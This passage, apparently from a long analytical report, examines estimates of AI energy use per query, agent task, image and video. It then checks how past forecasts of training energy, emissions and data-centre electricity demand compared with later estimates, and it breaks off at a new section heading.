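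Nobody has measured the energy of such long cached contexts on a commercial service. Vartziotis and colleagues' method was accurate to within 5 to 27% for requests with 500 input tokens, but the typical request in the logs had over 150,000. They concede that their result is towards the high end of the plausible range. If reading memory took only as much energy as an H100 uses at full speed, their lower estimate would fall from 105 to 33 kWh. A total of several tens of kWh therefore seems more likely than 10 or 250 kWh.

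Estimates for other users vary as widely. Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, a repost of an article by Hausfather, estimates energy use from Hausfather's own Claude Code history. Couch estimates 41 Wh for a single coding session, while Hausfather estimates 600 Wh. Their daily estimates differ only about twofold, so they may define a session differently.

| Source | What the figure covers | Wh | Method |
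|---|---|---|---|
| Couch | Median day | 1,300 | Token logs |
| Hausfather, in Skeptical Science | Average day | 3,000 | Token logs |
| Vartziotis and colleagues | Average working day | 4,900 | Token logs |
| Hausfather, in Skeptical Science | One delegated task | 150 | Token logs |
| Luo and colleagues | One task | 830 | Whole-server measurement |

Please Engage's *I'm Not Sweating My AI Energy Usage* (2026) compares Couch's median day of 1,300 Wh with a gaming PC that drew about 500 watts more than the blogger's usual computer. At that rate, the day equals about two and a half hours of gaming. Fast Company Middle East printed Hausfather's figure per task as 150 kilowatt-hours instead of 150 watt-hours, which is a thousand times too high. The same article says the task used 600 times as much energy as a chatbot query, which is true only of the watt-hour figure.

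The only measured figure in the table, 830 Wh, comes from Luo and colleagues' tests on 50 real software problems. The agent had the server to itself, and the GPUs were nearly idle whenever it ran a command or a test. It used 63 times as much energy per output token as the same server used for many simultaneous chat requests. Most of that gap comes from the lack of batching. The maths problems, which the server also handled one at a time, used 32 times as much energy per token as batched chat. The agent's growing context and idle periods therefore account for only a further factor of two. A busy commercial service would probably use far less than 830 Wh for the same task.

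Agents can also delegate parts of a job to other agents. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) measured the energy used on five kinds of software task when a model was asked directly and when one, two or four agents did the work. Energy use generally rose with the complexity of the set-up.

The number of tokens used is another source of error. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, first assumed that an agent uses about 140 million tokens in an eight-hour workday, then lowered this to about 10 million based on data on real use. The engineer's logs come to about 20 million per working day, so the first assumption was probably several times too high.

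### Images and video

Image and video generators usually start from random noise and refine it in a series of steps, so their energy use depends on the number of steps, the resolution and, for video, the number of frames. Chung and colleagues found a 20-fold range in energy use among image models. Hunyuan-DiT 1.2, with 1.5 billion parameters, used more energy than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with 8.1 billion, largely because it ran 50 steps instead of 28. An estimate based only on model size would have ranked the two in the wrong order. Bahi's reference value for one image is 1.2 Wh.

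In Chung and colleagues' tests, generating one video used between 7 and 322 Wh of GPU energy. The highest figure is for HunyuanVideo, which produced 129 frames at 720p. A video used 140 to 6,300 times as much energy as a chat answer, which took 0.05 Wh in the same tests. The IEA's "hundreds or thousands" of times therefore fits video and a 150 Wh agent task, but a typical reasoning answer uses only tens of times as much energy as a chat answer.

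Bahi's range for a short video is even wider, from 4.3 to 944 Wh. The 944 Wh figure comes from an analysis that doubled the GPU energy to allow for the rest of the system. These measurements are all for open models, and no company has published a measurement for its commercial video generator.

Answering questions about existing images and videos also uses more energy than answering text-only questions. Chung and colleagues found that an image in the input raised the energy per token by a factor of 1.1 to 5.2, and a video by 1.3 to 15. With a small model, the GPU often waited for the CPU to prepare the frames.

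### Why a median cannot give a total

Hausfather's article points out that the small figures for a single prompt seem hard to reconcile with the enormous total use of AI data centres. Both can be right if a few requests use most of the energy. Suppose a service answers ten queries, using Oviedo and colleagues' figures of 0.31 Wh for each of nine short ones and 3.91 Wh for one long one:

- Total: 9 × 0.31 + 3.91 = 6.70 Wh
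- Mean: 6.70 ÷ 10 = 0.67 Wh
- Median: 0.31 Wh
- Median × 10 = 3.1 Wh, less than half the true total

The median is the middle value, so it stays the same however much energy the largest request uses. If the tenth query were a 150 Wh agent task, the total would be 153 Wh and the median would still be 0.31 Wh. Multiplying the median by ten would give 3.1 Wh, about one forty-ninth of the actual total. Only the mean can be multiplied by the number of queries to get the total, because it is the total divided by that number.

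The engineer's logs have the same gap between median and mean. Vartziotis and colleagues' method gives a median of 18.5 Wh per request and a mean of 64.7 Wh. Multiplying the median by the 3,829 requests gives 71 kWh, while the total by the same method is 248 kWh. EcoLogits' estimates are much lower, but their mean is also nearly three times the median.

Oviedo and colleagues estimate that a billion queries a day would use 0.73 GWh if all were short and 1.7 GWh if one in ten were long. The long queries would then account for about 60% of the energy, or roughly 10 Wh each, including spare machines and networking. This average is well above the 3.91 Wh median because some long answers are much longer than others. The researchers chose one in ten so that long queries would produce about half of all tokens, as they do in traffic data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models.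 With efficiency gains of 1.5 to 3 times, the total falls to 0.8 GWh.

That scenario leaves out the long inputs and tool use of coding agents. If 1% of the billion daily queries were agent tasks using 150 Wh each, they would use 1.5 GWh a day, about twice as much as the other 99%. The typical user might not notice any change. According to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), over 90% of American AI users rely on free chatbots, where a 100-word message takes about 0.6 Wh, including a share of the energy used to develop the model.

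## Forecasts of the growth of training

The estimates so far concern models or services that already existed, but researchers have also forecast the energy use and emissions of training models not yet built, usually by extending a trend. In 2018 OpenAI reported that the computation used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. In 2021 an MIT-led group warned that training a better image classifier could emit as much carbon dioxide as New York City does in a month. In 2022 Google researchers predicted that emissions from training would level off and then fall.

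The electricity a training run uses is its total computation divided by the computation its chips do per kilowatt-hour, so a forecaster has to predict both. By Epoch AI's estimates, training Grok 4 in 2025 took about 240 times as much energy as training GPT-3 in 2020, because computation rose about 1,600-fold while computation per kilowatt-hour rose only about 6.6-fold. The forecasts were wrong mostly because each treated one of these quantities as fixed or as growing at a constant rate.

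### The price of a lower error rate

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers have used since 2010 to compare image classifiers. A classifier sorts each test photograph into one of 1,000 categories, and its error rate is the share it gets wrong. In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) gathered 1,058 papers on image classification and four other tasks to find out how much computation each improvement took. For ImageNet, they plotted error against computation, both on logarithmic scales, and fitted a line with a slope of −0.11.

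That slope means that computation grows with roughly the ninth power of the improvement (1 ÷ 0.11 ≈ 9), so halving the error rate takes 2⁹, or about 500, times as much computation. Given the statistical uncertainty, the exponent could be from 7 to 13.9, which would put the increase between 128 and about 15,000 times.

In theory, the computation needed to train a deep learning model grows with at least the fourth power of the improvement in its performance. Improving a model by a factor of k takes at least k² times as much data. Deep learning models work best with more parameters than data points, so the number of parameters must also grow by a factor of k². The computation depends on the product of the two, so it grows by a factor of at least k⁴.

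The forecast itself appeared in *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* (2021), an article by the same four researchers in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. It has three steps:

1. The error rate of the best ImageNet models had been falling since 2012. Extending that fall gives 5% in 2025, down from 11.5% in the 2020 paper.
2. Extending the fitted relation between error and computation, a model with 5% error would need 10²⁸ FLOP, about 100,000 times as much as the 11.5% model.
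3. At the costs and emissions per unit of computing in Strubell and colleagues' 2019 paper, that run would cost $100 billion and emit 10 billion pounds of CO2, or 4.5 million tonnes.

The second step does not follow from the ninth power. Going from 11.5% to 5% is a 2.3-fold improvement, and 2.3⁹ is about 1,800. The factor of 100,000 seems to come from another fit in the same paper, which measured computation as the number of chips times their speed times the hours they ran. That fit gave an exponent of about 14, and 2.3¹⁴ is about 116,000. Thompson and colleagues called this measure less precise because it counts time when the chips were waiting. With the ninth power, the exponent the article explains, the cost would have been about $2 billion instead of $100 billion.

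An exponential curve fitted the same data about as well as the straight line, and it implied that a 5% error rate would take 10³⁶ FLOP. The data were not enough to show which was right, but in every version of the forecast the next improvement would be expensive.

### What the forecast took from the 2019 paper

Patterson and colleagues wrote in 2022 that Thompson's group had extrapolated from "faulty estimates in another paper", meaning the architecture search estimate that was 88 times too high. The Thompson group's 2020 paper repeats the inflated count of more than 2 million GPU-hours, but only to illustrate how fast computation was growing, in a passage separate from the ImageNet projection.

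The projection took only the rate for converting GPU-hours to CO2 from the 2019 paper, and the error in the search estimate cannot have affected that rate. The 2019 table gives 626,155 pounds of CO2 for 2.19 million GPU-hours of searching and 192 pounds for the 672 GPU-hours of training the big Transformer. Both come to 0.29 pounds per GPU-hour.

At GPT-3's rate of 552 tonnes for 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, training with 10²⁸ FLOP would emit about 18 million tonnes, four times the forecast. The forecast's conversion from computation to emissions was therefore, if anything, too low for the hardware of 2020, although Thompson and colleagues rounded everything to the nearest power of ten, which can shift a figure threefold. At Grok 4's estimated emissions and cost per FLOP, the same computation would emit about 3 million tonnes and cost about $10 billion. The forecast's carbon rate has thus proved more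 accurate than its price, which was about ten times too high by 2025.

### ImageNet since the forecast

Nobody has trained the $100 billion image classifier, so the forecast cannot be compared with an actual cost. Thompson and colleagues did not expect anyone to train it, and wrote that extrapolating so far would be unreasonable if it assumed that researchers would follow the curve to the end. They expected researchers facing such costs either to find more efficient methods or to give up on the problem, in which case progress would "languish". The forecast is therefore conditional on methods and hardware staying as they were, and the fair way to assess it is to check its steps separately.

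The date was wrong on the original test. In May 2026, the best accuracy on the leaderboard in CodeSOTA's *ImageNet-1k, still the deciding test* was 91.0%, an error rate of 9%. The leaderboard lists only 22 results and may have missed a better one. But Thompson and colleagues gave the same error rate as the state of the art in 2022, so the leaderboard suggests no progress in four years.

Part of the reason is that some ImageNet photographs have wrong labels, and others show several objects but carry only one label. Peychev, Müller and colleagues, in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, report that the best models already exceed 95% accuracy on newer sets of labels. Kisel (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, describes relabelling 625 of the 1,000 categories and reports that scores depend critically on label quality. A model that names an object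 correctly is still marked wrong if the label is wrong, and more computation cannot fix that. The fitted line does not account for this limit, so its forecast for a 1% error rate (10³⁷ FLOP) is fairly meaningless.

Models have passed the 5% target on the corrected labels, and they must have used far less than 10²⁸ FLOP, because Grok 4, the largest known training run in any field, used about 5 × 10²⁶, a twentieth of that. This comparison is a little unfair to Thompson and colleagues, who fitted their line to errors on the original labels.

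They lowered the forecast themselves. In a 2022 revision of *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, based on 80 ImageNet models, computation explained 71% of the variation in error, up from 43%. The exponent rose to about 12, so halving the error now took more than 5,000 times the computation. Even so, the requirement for 5% fell by a factor of 100:

| | Computation (FLOP) | Emissions (tonnes) | Cost |
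|---|---|---|---|
| 5% error, 2020–21 forecast | 10²⁸ | 4.5 million | $100 billion |
| 5% error, 2022 revision | 10²⁶ | 45,000 | $1 billion |
| Grok 4 (2025), Epoch AI's estimate | 5 × 10²⁶ | 154,000 | $490 million |

The requirement fell because the best model's error had dropped from 11.5% to 9%, and because the exponent from the cruder measure, which the projection again seems to use, had dropped from about 14 to 10.8. The forecast changed 100-fold in two years with no change of method, so it was too imprecise to support a dollar figure.

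The usual criticism of the forecast is that it ignored better algorithms. Thompson and colleagues reasonably answer in the 2022 revision that the line is fitted to models from many different years, so the newer ones already include the better methods of their time. They also tried a version with a separate allowance for the passage of time. In that version, three years of better methods were worth a tenfold increase in computation, but the computation needed rose more steeply as error fell, with the exponent increasing from 12.1 to 15.5. The two changes nearly cancel for a cut in error from 9% to 5% over three years, which requires about a 1,300-fold increase in computation without the allowance and about an 800-fold increase with it.

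The forecast held hardware fixed, pricing a 2025 model on 2020 chips. It also underestimated how much companies would pay. The 2022 revision still described the costs of reaching its targets as prohibitive, including the $1 billion for 5% error. Three years later, xAI spent roughly half that on one language model that used five times the computation. Money that might have gone into image classifiers went into models that could also do many other things.

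### "Plateau, then shrink"

In a 2022 article, Patterson and colleagues at Google predicted that the total carbon footprint of training would "at first plateau and then shrink" during the 2020s if everyone in the field adopted four practices. These were choosing efficient model designs, using chips built for machine learning, training in efficient cloud data centres and picking locations with clean electricity. In the version published in the magazine *Computer*, they predicted a decline by 2030.

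Their main evidence was a single task, training a translation model to the quality of the original 2017 Transformer. They started from an Nvidia P100 in an average data centre and ended with a newer design called Primer on Google's TPU v4 in 2021. Emissions fell 747-fold:

| Change, 2017 to 2021 | Reduction in emissions |
|---|---|
| More efficient model (Primer) | 4.2 times |
| Newer chips (TPU v4 instead of P100) | 13.7 times |
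| PUE of Google's data centre instead of the average 1.60 | 1.4 times |
| Cleaner electricity in Iowa | 9.0 times |
| All four | 747 times |

Energy use fell 83-fold, and the rest of the reduction in emissions came from the choice of location, with Google's clean energy purchases counted hour by hour. Two of the four reductions can hardly be repeated. A data centre with a PUE of 1.1 can cut its energy use by at most another 9%, and a developer can gain from moving to Iowa only once. Part of the gain from newer chips was also one-time, because Nvidia had designed the P100 for graphics.

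The larger problem is that developers in 2021 did not want another model of the 2017 Transformer's quality. In Patterson and colleagues' second example, developers used part of an efficiency gain to build a better model. Google's GLaM, a 2021 language model that uses only 8% of its parameters for each token, took 456 MWh to train, against 1,287 for GPT-3. Its emissions were 14 times lower, at 40 tonnes against 552, because it also ran on a grid about five times cleaner. But GLaM was better than GPT-3, and Patterson and colleagues calculate that training it only to match GPT-3 would have taken half the energy.

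Patterson and colleagues measured machine learning's share of Google's total energy use during one week in April of 2019, 2020 and 2021. Each time it was between 10 and 15%, although machine learning accounted for 70 to 80% of the company's FLOP. Inference took three fifths of machine learning's energy and training two fifths. Nobody had published such measurements from inside a large company before, and they refuted the idea that machine learning was about to consume most of Google's electricity.

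These figures are weaker support for a plateau. The article acknowledges that Google's energy use was rising every year, so even a constant share of it would have grown in absolute terms. The share could also have grown by half, from 10 to 15%, and stayed within the range.

Energy use has instead grown since then, at least for the largest training runs. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that the power drawn by these runs had been growing 2.2-fold a year and had passed 100 megawatts. Almost all the growth comes from using more chips, because the power per GPU rises by only a few percent a year. The energy per run has grown faster, about threefold a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4, because the runs also last longer.

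Training emissions also grew, from 552 tonnes for GPT-3 to an estimated 154,000 tonnes for Grok 4. That is about a 280-fold increase, or about 130-fold if the lower estimate for Grok 4 in Stanford's AI Index is right.

Google used 15.4 TWh in 2020. If the April week was typical of the year, training took 0.6 to 0.9 TWh of that, including all research and development. Epoch AI estimates that the final training run of Grok 4 alone used 0.31 TWh, a third to a half as much.

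The prediction was conditional on developers following the recommended practices, and xAI went against the advice about location by running its data centre on gas turbines. But training Grok 4 at the Oklahoma site where Google trained GLaM, at 88 grams per kWh, would still have emitted about 27,000 tonnes, or 49 times GPT-3's emissions. The developers of the largest models had largely adopted the other practices by then. xAI trained on Nvidia H100s, which are built for this work, and Epoch AI assumes a PUE of 1.2 for its data centre.

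Patterson and colleagues forecast the emissions of all training, not of the largest run, and nobody has published that total. It is very unlikely to have stayed flat while the largest runs grew, because smaller runs would have had to shrink to match. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that training and experiments each took about a third of the power used for AI, when that power was growing quickly. Training emissions could still fall by 2030, but the plateau that was forecast to come first has not appeared.

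### A doubling every 3.4 months

OpenAI's trend came from *AI and Compute*, a 2018 blog post by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez. A doubling every 3.4 months is an 11.5-fold increase a year, which Thompson and colleagues give as about tenfold.

Later counts show much slower growth. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of four to six, which means it doubles roughly every five months. For AI models in general, its *Data on AI Models* gives growth of 4.4-fold a year since 2010.

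The difference between doubling times of 3.4 and five months compounds. Extending OpenAI's 3.4-month rate from GPT-3 for five years gives 6.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP for the largest run of 2025, about 130 times the compute used to train Grok 4. At Grok 4's cost and energy per FLOP, the forecast run would have cost $63 billion and used 40 TWh, about a twelfth of what the world's data centres used that year.

Training grew quickly at first because it started from a very small base. AlexNet, the model that made deep learning famous, trained on two GPUs for five to six days in 2012. By 2019, Google's image classifier Noisy Student was training on about 1,000 TPUs for six days. Thompson and colleagues put the total gain from moving to GPUs at about 35-fold, and most of the remaining increase came from running more machines for longer. A large company can easily afford to go from two chips to 1,000, but it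 cannot repeat that multiplication many times.

Thompson and colleagues also objected in 2022 that a trend like OpenAI's combines models for different tasks, so it mixes growth within one task with a move towards tasks that need more computation, such as playing Go. Epoch AI's counts have a similar weakness. Its lists also cover different models from OpenAI's, so some of the gap between the rates may come from the selection of models rather than a real slowdown. Alex Lyzhov had already questioned OpenAI's trend in a 2021 analysis titled *"AI and Compute" Trend Isn't Predictive of What Is Happening*.

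The 2018 trend did not account for cost. According to Epoch AI, the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year, while computing performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. To sustain the trend's 11.5-fold annual increase in computation, developers would have had to raise their spending almost eightfold every year.

### Forecasting power to 2030

Epoch AI's newer forecast, made with the Electric Power Research Institute, estimates demand and efficiency separately. It divides the growth in computation by the growth in chip efficiency and by the growth in the length of runs, since a longer run spreads the same work over more days and needs less power at any moment. Computation has grown four- to fivefold a year, the efficiency of leading chips by 40%, and run length by 26 to 50%. Taking values from the middle of those ranges:

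4.5 ÷ 1.4 ÷ 1.4 = 2.3-fold growth in power a year

This is close to the 2.2 that Epoch AI found by looking at the power of the training clusters directly.

Epoch AI forecasts that the largest single training run in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts, with power growing 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year. The upper end assumes that runs stop getting much longer. Many already last over 100 days, and developers don't want to wait longer for a result in such a fast-moving field. If they keep increasing computation at the same rate, they will need more chips running at once. But they might let computation grow more slowly, which would make the forecast too high. Epoch AI also did not model in detail whether power companies could supply this much electricity.

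Evidence from the first year is mixed. In *Frontier training power draw*, Poleg charts the largest runs in Epoch AI's database up to August 2026 and finds that power has increased about twentyfold since GPT-3. That is about 1.6-fold a year over six years, slower than the 2.2-fold in the forecast's lower case. At that rate, power would grow from 100 megawatts in 2025 to only about one gigawatt in 2030. However, the chart leaves out undisclosed runs, so the true growth may be faster.

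According to Epoch AI's overview page *AI energy use*, the record power capacity of a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024 (2.3-fold a year). Operators can also use such a site for inference and experiments, so its capacity is an upper limit on the power of a training run there.

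## Forecasts of total electricity use

A power company deciding whether to build a new plant needs to know how much electricity all the data centres in its area will use, not how much one training run or one query takes. People have forecast such totals since the 1990s, and some forecasts have been too high and others too low. Nobody meters all the world's data centres, so most of the figures available for checking a forecast are also estimates, made after the fact.

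### Three ways to calculate a total

The simplest method of estimating total electricity use multiplies the energy of one query by the number of queries. The estimate is inaccurate if the chosen query is not typical, and it leaves out training, experiments and the AI that runs unseen inside other services.

Another method multiplies the number of servers sold by the power each one draws and the hours in a year, then adds cooling. This covers all the work the servers do, but few companies publish their sales, and a forecast also needs a guess at future sales. Mytton and Ashtine, in *Sources of data center energy estimates*, reviewed 258 estimates from 46 publications and found that 43% of the publications relied on private data from one market research company, IDC. Estimates that look independent may therefore share the same errors. About a tenth of the sources behind the estimates had broken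 web links.

The third method projects a past total forward, often in line with a measure of demand such as internet traffic. It fails when the energy used per unit of demand changes, and the error grows each year. The highest estimate for 2030 in Mytton and Ashtine's review was 8,253 TWh, about 17 times what data centres used in 2025.

### Forecasts before the AI boom

The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey recalled in a UC Santa Barbara article that some analysts in the late 1990s projected information technology would use half of US electricity within a decade. In 2006, US servers and data centres used about 1.5% of the country's electricity.

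*Report to Congress on Server and Data Center Energy Efficiency* (Brown, Masanet and colleagues, 2007) estimated from a count of servers that US data centres used 61 TWh in 2006. This was 1.5% of the country's electricity and more than twice what they had used in 2000. The report projected that use would nearly double again by 2011, to more than 100 TWh, if efficiency kept improving at its current pace.

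Data centre electricity use grew more slowly than the 2007 forecast. *My new study of data center electricity use in 2010* (Koomey, 2011) found that it had risen by about 36% in the US and 56% worldwide between 2005 and 2010, after doubling in the previous five years. Growth slowed mainly because companies had installed fewer servers than expected, rather than because servers had become more efficient. The study put US data centres at 1.7 to 2.2% of national electricity use in 2010, or 69 to 89 TWh if the national total had hardly changed since 2006. The 2007 forecast implies about 90 TWh for 2010, roughly 15% above the middle of that range.

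Forecasts based on internet traffic did much worse. In *On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology* (2015), Anders Andrae and Tomas Edler scaled up data centres' 2010 electricity use in line with their traffic, less an allowance for better efficiency. They expected traffic to grow by about 25% a year, and their middle scenario was 2,967 TWh in 2030, or 7.5% of the world's electricity, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Data centres electricity consumption expected to soar by 2030*. Their 2030 figure is three times the IEA's current projection for that year.

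The assumed rate of efficiency improvement strongly affects the forecast from such a model. Mytton and Ashtine point out that Andrae and Edler capped the improvement at 5% a year from 2022 without explaining why. If traffic grows by 25% a year and the energy per unit of traffic falls by 5%, electricity use rises by 19% a year and quadruples in about eight years.

Andrae has since lowered the forecasts, but Data Center Dynamics reports that the old figures still appear out of context. *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) cites another prediction, that AI could use as much as 20% of the world's energy by 2025. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* puts AI's actual share in 2025 at 0.1 to 0.2% of primary energy, so the 20% figure was 100 to 200 times too high.

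### Six per cent growth in eight years

*Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (Masanet et al., 2020) disputed "simplistic analyses" in which data centres' energy use had doubled in a decade and would triple or quadruple in the next. Masanet and his co-authors Shehabi and Koomey had worked on the 2007 report to Congress. They estimated that the world's data centres used 194 TWh in 2010 and 205 TWh in 2018, an increase of 6%. The amount of computing rose by 550% over the same period, according to *Study: Data centers use less energy than expected* (Axios, 2020).

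Koomey (2020), in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use*, lists the changes that offset the demand:

| | 2018 compared with 2010 |
|---|---|
| Virtual machines (the measure of computing) | 6.5 times as many |
| Servers needed per workload | one fifth |
| Physical servers | 30% more |
| Energy intensity of servers | one quarter |
| Storage energy per terabyte | almost one tenth |
| PUE | 25% lower |

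One server can run many virtual machines, which are programs that behave like separate computers. Many companies used to keep their own servers, which did little work most of the time. When they moved their programs to large cloud data centres, fewer machines did the same work. The first three rows of the table are consistent, because 6.5 times as many workloads, each needing a fifth as many servers, require 1.3 times as many servers.

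Companies can save electricity by moving their computing into large, efficient data centres only once, and Mytton points out in *AI data center energy in 2026* that the major AI companies already run their models in the largest and most efficient ones. Cooling adds little to the electricity use of these sites, and idle machines accounted for only 10% of the energy of Google's median prompt, so better cooling and fuller use of machines would not save much more. Better chips and models can still save a great deal, but so far demand has grown faster than they have improved.

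In 2020, Masanet and colleagues projected that data centers would use 209.6 TWh in 2023 if existing trends continued, and thought there was enough efficiency left to absorb one more doubling of demand. The IEA later estimated that data centers used 415 TWh in 2024, after growth of 12% a year since 2017. That growth rate implies 210 TWh for 2018, very close to the 2020 paper's figure for that year, but about 370 TWh for 2023. The projection was only about 57% of that. Masanet had warned in 2020 that projections of computing's energy use would not be accurate beyond a few years.

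Data centres' electricity use grew rapidly in some places even while the world total stayed flat. According to Mytton and Ashtine, Ireland's statistics office found from metered data that data centres' use there rose from 1.2 TWh in 2015 to 3.0 TWh in 2020.

### Counting AI servers

The most quoted early forecast for AI alone comes from the 2023 commentary that also gave the figure of 3 Wh per query. De Vries started from an analyst's prediction that Nvidia could sell 1.5 million AI servers in 2027:

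1. 1.5 million servers × 6.5 to 10.2 kW = 9.75 to 15.3 gigawatts
2. 9.75 to 15.3 gigawatts × 8,760 hours = 85 to 134 TWh a year

De Vries forecast that AI would use 85 to 134 TWh in 2027. The IEA estimates that data centres focused on AI used 155 TWh in 2025, which passes the top of that range two years early. The IEA expects them to use 465 TWh in 2030. If their use grows at a constant percentage rate until then, it will be about 240 TWh in 2027, and de Vries's forecast will have been 0.35 to 0.56 times actual use.

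De Vries mentioned two weaknesses that partly cancel. The forecast assumes that servers always run at full power, which makes it too high, and it leaves out cooling, which makes it too low. A larger problem is that it counts only the servers sold in 2027, although most of those sold in the years before would still be running. De Vries expected Nvidia to deliver 100,000 servers in 2023. If sales had grown by the same percentage each year to reach 1.5 million in 2027, the total sold by the end of that year would be about 2.9 million, or about twice as many as the forecast counts. Including them all, with servers running at 65% of rated power and a PUE of 1.2, gives 131 to 205 TWh.

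The same researcher, now publishing as de Vries-Gao, replaced the forecast with a new method in *Artificial intelligence: Supply chain constraints and energy implications* (2025). Nearly all leading AI chips go through advanced packaging, in which the manufacturer mounts the processor and its memory on a shared base. The Taiwanese company TSMC does most of this work and could not keep up with orders in 2023 and 2024, so its packaging capacity limits how many AI chips its customers could have received.

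Analysts estimated that TSMC packaged 126,500 wafers, the silicon discs on which chips are made, in 2023 and 327,400 in 2024. Nvidia used just under half. One wafer yields about 29 chips of the H100 generation, so Nvidia could have made about 3.3 million of them in 2024. De Vries-Gao multiplied such counts by each chip's rated power:

| | Nvidia and AMD chips | All TSMC packaging |
|---|---|---|
| Rated power of chips made in 2023–24 | 3.8 GW | 6.7 GW |
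| With the rest of the server (79% more) | 6.8 GW | 12.0 GW |
| At 65% of rated power and a PUE of 1.2 | 5.3 GW | 9.4 GW |
| Electricity in a full year | 46 TWh | 82 TWh |

The right-hand column is less certain. It includes Google's TPUs, whose size and power Google has not disclosed, so de Vries-Gao assumed that power rises in proportion to the wafers used. The estimate also depends on analysts' private models and on the 65% figure, which could plausibly be between 55% and 75%.

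The estimate of 46 to 82 TWh is far below the IEA's 155 TWh for the same year, but it excludes chips made in 2025. TSMC planned to double its capacity again that year, and de Vries-Gao calculated that this could bring the total power demand of AI systems to 23 gigawatts by December. If demand had risen steadily from 9.4 to 23 gigawatts that year, AI systems would have used about 142 TWh, only 8% less than the IEA's figure. The agreement is encouraging because the two estimates start from different data, one from packaged wafers and the other from server shipments.

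De Vries-Gao's university announced the study under the headline *AI rapidly on its way to becoming the largest energy consumer* (VU Amsterdam, 2025). A constant draw of 23 gigawatts would use about 200 TWh a year, or 0.6% of the world's electricity.

### AI answers for every Google search

In his 2023 commentary, De Vries also calculated that the servers needed to answer every Google search with a language model would use 29.2 TWh a year, about as much as Ireland. New Street Research separately estimated 22.8 TWh, based on 400,000 servers. De Vries called this scenario a worst case and thought it unlikely to happen quickly, because the servers would cost about $100 billion and Nvidia could not make them fast enough.

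In 2026 the IEA calculated that running all conventional internet searches as simple AI text queries would use less than 4 TWh a year. Ritchie shows the calculation as 10 billion queries a day at 1 Wh each, or 3.65 TWh a year. De Vries's figure is eight times that because his server count was sized for 27.6 billion searches a day, 2.8 times as many, and each answer used 2.9 Wh instead of 1 Wh.

Even 1 Wh is high for a simple text answer. At 0.3 Wh per answer, the total would be about 1.1 TWh. Some of the gap since 2023 reflects improvements in chips and models, but the estimated number of searches was too high from the start.

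### The IEA's forecast for 2026

In early 2024 the IEA forecast that data centres and cryptocurrency mining together would use between 620 and 1,050 TWh in 2026. Tanner and colleagues repeated the upper figure in 2026 as a possible total for data centres alone. They also give 415 TWh for 2024 and 945 TWh for 2030. If all three figures were right, data centres' electricity use would more than double between 2024 and 2026 and then fall by a tenth by 2030.

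The top of the forecast, 1,050 TWh, is 2.2 times the 485 TWh that data centres used in 2025, but the forecast is for 2026 and includes Bitcoin. Two trackers put Bitcoin's electricity use at 81 and 132 TWh a year in July 2022, according to Mytton and Ashtine. Subtracting those amounts from the forecast range leaves roughly 490 to 970 TWh for data centres alone. If their use grows by another 17% in 2026, it will reach about 570 TWh, near the bottom of that range. The top would then be 1.7 times the actual figure.

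The IEA's next forecast has been more accurate so far. Data centres' electricity use grew by 17% in 2025, which the IEA describes as in line with its projections from that April. World electricity demand grew by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Use by AI-focused data centres rose by 50%, though the IEA does not say whether it had expected that. It has raised its central projection for 2030 only slightly, from 945 to 950 TWh.

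One year is a short test, and the check is not fully independent. According to Mytton, the IEA's model extends a method from the US government's Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL) that starts from equipment shipments. If that method assumed too much power per server, the projection and the later estimate would both be too high and would still agree.

Estimates for the US give some outside support. Mytton lists three, including one from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which counts existing and announced data centres instead of server shipments:

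| Source | Recent use (TWh) | Forecast (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| LBNL, 2024 | 176 in 2023 | 325–580 in 2028 |
| IEA, 2025 | 183 in 2024 | 426 in 2030 |
| EPRI, 2026 | 177–192 in 2024 | 383–793 in 2030 |

The three agree closely about the recent past and much less about the future. LBNL's range implies growth of 13 to 27% a year. Mytton doubts the highest scenarios, because companies have a strong financial reason to improve efficiency. The IEA's four global scenarios for 2030 all lie within about 100 TWh of its central one. Ritchie explains that data centres take several years to build, so much of the growth to 2030 is already settled.

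### Why an error per query barely changes the total

A tenfold error in the energy of a chatbot query makes little difference to these totals. At 10 billion text queries a day, raising the estimate from 0.3 to 3 Wh per query adds about 10 TWh a year, compared with the 155 TWh that AI-focused data centres used in 2025.

The IEA bases its total on servers and their power, not on the number of queries. A server's power changes much less than the amount of work it does, so a forecaster can estimate its electricity use almost correctly even after badly misjudging how many answers it produces in an hour.

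Greater efficiency does not necessarily reduce total electricity use either. If each answer takes less computing, a company can use the same chips to serve more people or run larger models. De Vries raised this possibility in 2023, citing Jevons' paradox, an economic argument in which greater efficiency makes something cheaper and people use so much more of it that total consumption rises. The IEA reports that the major AI providers' active users tripled in a year while their revenue rose fivefold.

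Ritchie asks what uses the rest of the 155 TWh, since 10 billion text queries a day would account for only about 2% of it, even at a generous 1 Wh each. Training may account for some of the rest, but Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's final run used only 0.31 TWh. Ritchie thinks the most plausible answer is AI built into other services, such as search summaries, social media feeds, advertising and translation. Video and long agent tasks also use some of the electricity.

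Published estimates disagree on how AI's electricity use divides between training and inference. Rottenberg and colleagues cite a 2022 article by Facebook researchers that put inference at 70% of AI's power use, training at 20% and experiments at 10%. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate for the industry put training and experiments at about a third each, leaving about a third for inference. Inference would have used about 110 TWh of the 155 TWh total under the first split and about 50 TWh under the second.

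AI's share is uncertain. Rottenberg and colleagues list the IEA's reasons: AI is increasingly hard to separate from other computing, companies publish little about how much energy each kind of work uses, and researchers define AI differently. An AI-focused data centre may also do other work, and ordinary data centres run some AI.

### Planned sites and double counting

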